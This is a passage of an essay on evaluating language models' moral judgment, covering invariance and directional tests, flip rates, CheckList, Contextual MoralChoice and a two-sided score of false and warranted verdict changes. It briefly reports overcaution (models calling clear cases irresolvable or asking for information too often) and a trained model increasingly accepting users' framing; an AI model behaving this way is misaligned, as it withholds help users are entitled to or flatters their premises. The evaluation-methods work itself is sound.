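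If a respondent finds both answers equally acceptable and picks at random, its verdict will change on half of all repetitions. If 30 per cent of the cases in a test are like this, the respondent would have a flip rate of 15 per cent without making any errors. Measuring the noise floor by repeating the same question would reveal random picking, but not a fixed habit such as always taking the first option when nothing else decides. A respondent with that habit would give the same answer each time the tester repeated the question, but would change it if the tester reversed the options. Someone whose values leave the two answers unranked could behave in the same way.

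Testers can offer neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, adds "equal" and "depends" as options and reports them separately. But models do not always use such options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models could toss a coin to choose between two patients, but they did so much less often than people. Models may be more likely to recommend a compromise than to answer that they cannot decide. Whatever the reason, a tester cannot assume that a model forced to choose was neutral between the options.

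A longer list of possible answers creates a related problem if every change counts equally. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, a move from "the other party is at fault" to "no one is at fault" counts as one flip, and so does a complete reversal of blame. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 72B had similar flip rates on the altered posts, at roughly 12 and 13 per cent. But only 28 per cent of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78 per cent of Qwen's. Flips of that kind affected about 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 10 per cent of Qwen's. The smaller shifts still matter to the other person in the quarrel, but they often occur where either verdict is defensible. Across the four models, verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed only the other party.

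### Checkers who see both versions

Testers often ask reviewers to confirm that a rewrite has kept the moral content of the original. Reviewers have to compare the two texts to find unintended changes, so they judge the rewrite already knowing what the original says, while the respondent sees only one of the texts.

One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits shortened a post about body image by deleting its opening sentence, in which the narrator said she was 21 years old, 5'4" tall and 200 pounds. A reviewer with both texts can see that the conflict is unchanged and picture the same woman in each, but someone with only the shorter text must guess her age and size, and so may judge a remark about her body differently. At least three of the four models changed their verdicts after the edit.

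The study's two reviewers found the core conflict intact in every altered post they checked. They may well have been right, but two posts can describe the same conflict and still give a reader different information about it. The reviewers also agreed on which posts contained unintended changes no more often than chance would predict.

Fisher's point about seeing two descriptions together therefore applies to people who validate a test as well as those who take it. Someone who reads both texts can use one to fill in information missing from the other, and so may judge them more alike than they are when read separately.

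### A respondent who never changes

The easiest way to get a perfect consistency score is to ignore the details of the case. A program that answered "the other party is at fault" to every Reddit post would have a flip rate of zero. It would also look fairly competent, because the four models gave that verdict on 56 per cent of the unaltered posts.

Kilov and colleagues note the same weakness in MORPH-1K, where a model that listed generic concerns such as harm, fairness and honesty for every case would appear perfectly stable. Unlike a simple flip rate, their measure includes a baseline that offers some protection. Such a model's lists would be as similar for unrelated cases as for two versions of one case, so its score would not rise above the baseline.

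In an invented example, a tester writes 100 pairs of cases and labels the difference within each pair irrelevant. In 20 pairs, the difference is in fact evidence that should change the verdict. A good reasoner changes its verdict on all 20 and, through noise or error, on 4 per cent of the other 80. It therefore averages 23.2 changes and a consistency score of 76.8 per cent. The table also includes a respondent who always gives the same answer and a careless one who changes 15 per cent of verdicts regardless of the evidence.

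| Respondent | Changes on the 20 pairs with evidence | Changes on the other 80 | Consistency score | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoner | 20 | 3.2 | 76.8% | 96.8 |
| Constant answerer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Careless respondent | 3 | 12 | 85% | 71 |

The last column counts a pair as correct if the verdict changed when it should have and stayed the same when it should have. The good reasoner scores highest on this measure but has the lowest consistency score.

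The size of the penalty depends on how often the hidden evidence is strong enough to change a verdict. A habit of rudeness, for example, may make someone more blameworthy without changing the verdict from innocent to guilty. If only 5 of the 20 pairs call for a new verdict and the good reasoner changes 4 per cent of the remaining 95, its score rises to 91.2 per cent, which is still lower than the constant answerer's.

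### Training a model to be consistent

A model can also become more consistent without ignoring the cases. Google DeepMind researchers saw this happen in *Consistency Is Not Validity* when they tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding it for arguing well.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could satisfy both conflicting duties in each. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the kinds of argument that won. Before and after training, the researchers tested the model on material that was not in the training set.

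| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options appeared in reverse order (680 ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the user's framing (1,391 posts asking for advice) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral from five options (709 fables) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options is morally irrelevant, so the first row shows a real improvement. The model recognised ambiguity slightly more often after training, so it did not achieve this by overlooking conflicts. But it became more willing to accept a user's account of what the problem was, and worse at identifying the moral of a fable. A tester who looked only at the first row would conclude that the model's moral judgment had improved.

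Even the gain in consistency did not carry over to a related task. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, its preference depended on their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent.

The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may accept the user's premises because that is the easiest way to reach one. They have not tested this directly, but another of their results fits the explanation. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt, without any training, reduced flips from reordering to 2.1 per cent but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29 per cent. The same examples also made the model side with the narrator much less often, so greater consistency need not make every other behaviour worse.

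The declines after training are small and come from one small model, which itself judged whether it had accepted a user's framing. A larger model that judged the same replies also found that acceptance increased, by 4.3 percentage points, but the two models often disagreed about individual replies. The fables can be scored without a model as judge, but each has only one official moral, and a reader might defend another. Two further training runs, each with one change to the method, also made verdicts steadier without improving judgment.

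### The case for strict invariance

There are reasons to want a chatbot to ignore how people describe themselves, even though a good reasoner may respond to it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry about fairness if verdicts depend on how well someone presents a case. Two people may have treated a friend equally badly, but one writes a calm, reflective account and the other an angry, rambling one. The calm tone is weak evidence of good character and much stronger evidence of education or practice in writing. Elkins and Chun raise a similar concern about institutions, where an analyst's phrasing could, without anyone noticing, determine the recommendation an ethics committee receives.

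These worries are more serious for a judge than for a private adviser, because a litigant who misleads a judge gains at someone else's expense, whereas a user who misleads an adviser usually gets worse advice. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models for two biases that could affect a court, and found that the models were less swayed by prestige than people are but more inclined to see victims as especially virtuous. A victim's apparent virtue should not make a defendant's sentence harsher.

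Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge whom no argument can move is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the more convincing advocate. They gave models 15 difficult appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, kept the facts the same, and varied which AI advocate argued each side. A model's decisions may change with the advocate because one advocate found a better legal argument, so Suttle and Lillis also compare the effect of legal content with that of rhetorical form.

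Manipulation gives another reason for caution. If a chatbot is gentler with people who express remorse, users will learn to express it, and the expression will become less informative. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this problem for decision-makers in general. Applied to remorse, their model has a person display an amount

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *η* is how remorseful the person really is, *γ* is skill at faking, *m* is how easy faking is for everyone, and *β* is the weight that the judge gives to the display. The more weight the judge gives it, the more people fake. The judge estimates true remorse as *βx* plus a constant, and wants the estimate to be accurate.

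In their illustration, a judge who ignored the possibility of faking would give the display a weight of 1. One who kept adjusting to people's behaviour would settle at 0.7, the weight that the evidence then justifies. But it would be better to commit to about 0.6, because people would then fake less and the display would stay informative. The judge would have to keep to that weight deliberately, even though the evidence would then justify about 0.75.

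The benefit is easy to calculate if skill at faking is unrelated to true remorse. The average squared error, as a share of the error from ignoring the display, is (1 − *β*)² + *kβ*⁴, where *k* measures how much faking there is. Setting *k* to 0.87 reproduces the weight of 0.7.

| Weight given to the display | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 0 (strict invariance) | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
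| 1 (no allowance for faking) | 87% |

On these numbers, strict invariance is the least accurate of the four policies. It becomes more attractive as remorse gets easier to fake, and typing a sentence of remorse takes almost no effort. If *k* were 100, the best weight would be about 0.16, and using it would remove less than a quarter of the error. A judge might reasonably give up that much accuracy to avoid favouring people who know what to say.

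Admissions of a habit raise a different problem, because few people would fake one. If a chatbot blames narrators more when they admit to having behaved this way before, those who learn this will leave the habit out, and the honest ones will be blamed more. Many courts restrict evidence of a defendant's past misconduct even though it can be informative, partly because jurors may give it too much weight. A chatbot that settles disputes between users could adopt a similar rule. An adviser helping someone to stop losing their temper should not, since the habit may be the most important fact in the conversation.

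A tester can therefore require a chatbot acting as a judge to keep its verdict the same when a cue changes, even if the cue carries evidence. A chatbot that changes its verdict then breaks a rule adopted for fairness, but it may still have weighed the evidence correctly.

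## Testing for stability and sensitivity together

A respondent who gives the same verdict on every case passes every invariance test. To detect this, a tester also needs a directional test, in which the verdict should move in a stated direction after a change. In the earlier example of a man who lies to his wife, changing the day belongs in an invariance test, while adding the surprise party belongs in a directional test because it should make the verdict more lenient.

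### From software to moral cases

When software engineers don't know a program's correct output, they can sometimes test it by checking whether two of its outputs are consistent with each other. For example, if every road is open in both directions, a route planner should find that the shortest routes from York to Leeds and from Leeds to York are equally long. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it to language software in a method called CheckList, which includes both invariance and directional tests.

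*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It points out that CheckList compares two outputs without checking whether either is correct. This is useful in ethics because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva note, moral judgment has no agreed right answers that would let a tester dismiss a changed verdict as ordinary error.

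One of CheckList's invariance tests changed the place names in tweets addressed to airlines, which should not affect how positive a tweet sounds. A directional test added a phrase such as "You are lame" and required only that the software not rate the tweet as noticeably more positive. One commercial product failed this test 34.6 per cent of the time. But a directional test of this kind cannot catch a program that always gives the same answer, such as one that calls every tweet neutral.

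Other directional tests in CheckList require the model's answer to change. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" mean the same thing, and they still would if "England" were replaced with "Turkey" in both. If it is replaced in only one, the model should answer that the questions differ.

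The two models tested were right about 91 per cent of the time on ordinary data. When a name changed in both questions, they wrongly changed their answer in 12 and 9 per cent of cases. When a name changed in only one question, they failed in 35 and 30 per cent of cases to recognise that the questions now differed. An invariance test alone would have missed this second, more common fault.

Research on image recognition suggests that training for stability can make this fault worse. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguished classifiers that are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task from those that are not sensitive enough to relevant changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then studied classifiers of handwritten digits that had been made resistant to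 small pixel changes. Altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, but an overly stable classifier still labels the image a 3.

One digit classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the original image's correct label for 87 per cent of test images, however anyone altered the pixels within a fixed limit. Tramèr and colleagues altered images within that limit to try to turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. Guessing among ten digits would achieve about 10 per cent.

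The guarantee relied on the assumption that every change below a certain size was irrelevant, but some of those changes mattered. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of the size of a change is no easier than recognising the digits. If, by some measure, every image of a digit were closer to other images of the same digit than to images of any other digit, anyone could recognise digits perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

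The same reasoning suggests that no simple program can certify that a change to a moral case is irrelevant. A program that always got this right could already do much of the moral judging that the tester wants to examine. For example, the word list that screened the additions in MORPH-1K can't guarantee that they are irrelevant. But a tester doesn't need a measure that works for every case. A few hundred well-chosen pairs may be enough, and people can debate each pair individually.

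### What a test of moral competence should vary

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues set out what such tests should include in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. As UAB Reporter explains, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has memorised the standard puzzles and the commentary on them may perform well without being competent. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to use unfamiliar cases whose expected answers are hard to guess, and to repeat each case in different wordings and formats.

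They also ask testers to account for moral multidimensionality, meaning that a verdict can depend on many features of a situation. They propose preparing a range of details, some morally relevant and others not, and substituting them into each question. Both kinds of detail are tested in the same case, so if a model changes its verdict because of the surprise party but not because of the day of the week, the tester knows that the difference does not come from one case being harder than another.

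*Moral evaluations*, a Stanford lecture by Moore and Gottlieb, describes two cases in which a man does not know that he is infertile and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one, the father insists on having sex with the man's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent and full disclosure. Either way, the child will be the husband's biological half-sibling, so a model that condemns anything resembling incest may condemn both.

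A model that condemns only the first version has made a sensible distinction, but the tester can't tell which difference mattered. The versions differ in whether they involve sex, secrecy, pressure on the wife and a clinic. Adding one version with a secret donation and another in which all three people agree to the sex would help separate the effect of secrecy from that of sex.

Haas and colleagues recognise that moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life, and suggest that testing may need a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations. This variation is a particular problem for directional tests, because people who agree that a fact matters may disagree about which way it should move the verdict.

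### Contextual MoralChoice

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on changes that they regard as morally relevant. They started with 680 dilemmas from MoralChoice, an earlier collection, each built around a rule such as "Do not kill". They kept those in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule, and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. After a manual review, the resulting collection, Contextual MoralChoice, contained 302 original scenarios and 585 variations.

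In one scenario, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The table shows how each variation changes this scenario and how far the variations shifted answers on average.

| Variation | Change to the hostage scenario | Number of variations | Average shift, 22 models | Average shift, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 | 10 points | 8.3 points |
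| Emotion | A recording includes the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 138 | 6 points | 10.5 points |
| Kinship | The hostages are your family | 178 | 5 points | 12.2 points |

Sauter and Schirmer measure the shift as a difference between two probabilities:

shift = *p*(rule-breaking action | variation) − *p*(rule-breaking action | original)

If a model picks killing the leader in 20 per cent of its answers to the original and 30 per cent of its answers to a variation, the shift is 10 percentage points. Each model answered each version 60 times, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. Averaging over these answers cancels much of the bias from how the question is asked.

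Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that were strict about the original scenarios shifted about as much as lenient ones. Sauter and Schirmer tested the models without extended reasoning, then retested GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 8B with it. The average shifts changed by no more than 1.5 points, except that Qwen3 8B's shift in response to stated consequences fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

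They also counted how often each model's preferred action changed, and compared this flip rate with the share of original scenarios on which the model was almost evenly split. This helps separate firm preferences that the new context overturned from choices that could easily have gone either way. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were rarely close to evenly split but still changed their choice fairly often.

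Sauter and Schirmer then surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios, showing each participant only one version of each. They told participants to follow their first intuition and not to assume details that the text did not state. People shifted their answers most when the scenario involved someone close to them, whereas most models did so when it spelled out the consequences. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that asking for quick intuitions may have favoured emotion and kinship over calculation.

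The order among people is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for kinship. The survey is good evidence that people respond to all three, but not that kinship affects them most. The model averages in the table come from a different set of scenarios, the 108 that have all three variations. Of the participants, 86 per cent had a European cultural background, so people from other backgrounds may respond differently.

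Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A model can match people on the original cases but respond differently when those cases change. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 8B each agreed with the survey on 45 per cent of the original scenarios, but the correlation between a model's shifts and people's shifts after an emotional description was 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and 0.37 for Qwen3 8B. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation must reach about 0.45 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so neither figure is strong evidence that the model's shifts follow people's.

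### When one reader's sensitivity is another's bias

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes, whereas a pure invariance test includes only those. Their original scenarios average 36 words, compared with 46 for the versions that state consequences and 49 for those with an emotional description. Some of the shift might come from adding any sentence, and testing a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much. Length is a less likely explanation for the kinship shift, since the kinship scenarios average 38 words.

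All three variations also favour breaking the rule. A model that became more likely to break rules whenever a story became more dramatic would appear sensitive to moral context. To rule this out, a tester could add facts that favour following the rule, such as a bystander who would also die in the attack on the gang's leader.

It is harder to decide whether the models should have shifted at all. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to make certain considerations more prominent without changing the available actions, the number of people or the core outcomes. Someone who thinks that only the facts should affect a verdict could therefore call the resulting shift a framing effect. The original hostage scenario already implies that the hostages will die unless someone kills the leader, so mentioning "innocent deaths" mostly repeats a known fact, but preventing "further crimes" is a new benefit. A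 model that changes its answer may be giving proper weight to that benefit or merely responding to the emphasis.

The other variations raise the same disputes about vividness and kinship as the earlier cases of the hospital patient and the drowning children. Readers may disagree about whether the screams are information or a distraction, and about whether a family tie can justify killing someone.

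Sauter and Schirmer accept that how sensitive a model should be is an open moral question. They suggest that a legal system might need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to give weight to relationships. They also show how to adjust the sensitivity of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. According to their fitted trend, the strongest setting against sensitivity would change the average shift for stated consequences from about 9 points to about −2. Without a matching test on irrelevant changes, it is unclear whether the adjusted model judges better or just responds less to changes.

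### A two-sided score

Once a tester has settled which differences are relevant, they can use two figures to record both kinds of error. Let F, for false changes, be the share of pairs with only irrelevant differences in which the verdict changes. Let W, for warranted changes, be the share of pairs with a relevant difference in which the verdict changes in the expected direction. Each relevant difference should be strong enough to call for a new verdict. W − F then measures how well the respondent distinguishes the two kinds of pair. Medical researchers summarise diagnostic tests in the same way, subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections.

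| Respondent | F | W | W − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between two verdicts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Usually tells relevant differences from irrelevant ones | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The constant answerer never changes its verdict, and the coin tosser often changes it when it should change, but neither responds to morally relevant context. In the earlier lie example, Ben scores 1, Clara 0 and Anna −1, even though Clara had the best flip rate. In the invented test of 100 pairs, the good reasoner would score 0.96 if the pairs were correctly labelled, while the constant and careless respondents would both score 0.

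The coin tosser's W of 0.50 depends on which pairs the tester counts. If every relevant pair counted, a coin tosser would move in the expected direction only a quarter of the time. But someone who already excuses the man's lie can't start excusing it when the surprise party is mentioned, so W should count only pairs in which the first verdict leaves room for the expected change. The tester should report how many pairs this leaves out. The tester should also include some changes that call for more leniency and some that call for less. If they all called for more, none of the pairs would count for someone who excused everything, so that person couldn't fail the test.

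Testers should report both figures beside the noise floor, because an F of 0.05 is no evidence that irrelevant changes have any effect if repeating the question changes as many verdicts. They should build the irrelevant and relevant pairs from the same vignettes where possible, because verdicts on borderline cases change more easily whatever the tester adds.

The difference W − F cannot replace W and F themselves. Someone with an F of 0.20 and a W of 0.95 also scores 0.75, but reacts to irrelevant changes four times as often as the respondent in the table. A court might prefer the steadier respondent, while someone seeking advice might prefer the one who misses fewer relevant changes. With 100 independent pairs of each kind, a score of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so a gap of 0.05 between two models could easily be due to sampling error.

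The choice of pairs also affects the score. A model may get a high W because the relevant differences are obvious, or a low F because the irrelevant ones are too weak to distract any model. Kilov and colleagues raise the second possibility in their paper on MORPH-1K, and they chose distractors that had affected models in earlier experiments partly for that reason.

Mislabelled pairs distort the results more. Suppose one in ten supposedly irrelevant pairs contains a relevant difference. The discriminating respondent's F would rise from 0.05 to about 0.125 (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80), and it would score worse only because it judged the mislabelled pairs well.

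### Controls and their limits

A tester can keep evidence out of the irrelevant pairs by stating the background that a wording might otherwise reveal. A vignette about a man who kept eight of his ten promises could say that most people in his position keep about eight. Readers would then have less to infer from whether a witness mentions the promises the man kept or the ones he broke. Leong's basketball experiment supports this approach, because people who already knew what counts as good shooting responded less to the wording. But testers can state only the background they think of, and the wording of the added sentence could also matter, since "most people break about two" might suggest something different from "most people keep about eight".

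If respondents are told that a computer chose the wording at random, the choice of wording gives them no evidence. If the two versions also mean the same thing, any remaining effect beyond noise is an error, though it may come from a habit that is usually harmless, as with Leong's students. The statement might make a language model answer more carefully than usual, because it suggests that the model is being tested.

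A tester can ask respondents what they inferred. After the quarrel about the husband's gift, for example, the tester could ask how likely it is that the narrator has reacted badly before. If respondents give the same estimate for both versions but different verdicts, beliefs about past behaviour do not explain the difference. However, people's reports about their own interpretations are unreliable. Mandel and Claus got very different answers when they asked people how they had understood the number in the sure option.

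Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a similar worry about models, whose explanations may justify a verdict after the fact without revealing what produced it. It is safer to ask a separate group of people the factual question, as Leong did, or to ask the model in a new conversation that does not request a verdict. This shows what a wording tends to suggest, but not what a particular respondent inferred from it.

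People who check the pairs for relevance should each see only one version, so that they cannot use one to fill in what the other leaves out. In the post about body image, for example, the edit removed the narrator's age and weight. One group could read the original and another the edited post, then answer the same questions about her age, her size and what the other person said. If the groups' answers differed, the edit would have changed the facts as readers understood them. Each group could also say whether particular details count for or against the narrator.

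This takes more people than a side-by-side comparison, and small groups may miss small differences. Raters can also agree and be wrong, especially if they share a prejudice or a culture. If the tester keeps only the pairs that raters agree on, the test may leave out the disputed cases where people most need good judgment.

The tester should write down the expected direction before collecting verdicts, but the right prediction isn't always obvious. Sauter and Schirmer cite research in which vivid descriptions of direct harm made people follow moral rules more strictly, while vivid descriptions of victims' suffering could make them more willing to break a rule to relieve it. Sauter and Schirmer therefore used emotional language only for suffering that breaking the rule would relieve.

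Directional tests don't measure how much a judgment shifts. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's choices shifted moderately when the text stated the harm that a ban would prevent, while some models went from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. A directional test counts this as a success, although it may be an overreaction. An upper limit on the shift would help, but setting one requires a view about how much the new fact should matter.

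Respondents also need to be able to answer "either is permissible", or "more information needed" when a vignette omits a crucial fact. Kilov and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had not adequately tested whether models can recognise when they need more information. A directional test could begin with "Ruth took the bicycle", and a sensible response would be to ask who owned it. Once the test adds that the bicycle belonged to a neighbour who had refused to lend it, the respondent should condemn Ruth.

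Models can call cases irresolvable or ask for more information too often. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, adding four examples to the prompt made a model call 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, up from 5 without the examples. A model that always asked for more information would have an F of zero, but its W would also be zero.

Testers should record refusals separately from verdicts. When a model never gave a valid answer to a scenario in one form of the question, Sauter and Schirmer treated it as evenly split between the two actions. If a model refused to answer the original but always chose to break the rule in the variation, it would appear to shift by 50 points on that form of the question, even if it would have broken the rule in the original too. Most of their models rarely refused, so this probably had little effect on the overall results, but it could matter a lot in a test of more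 cautious models.
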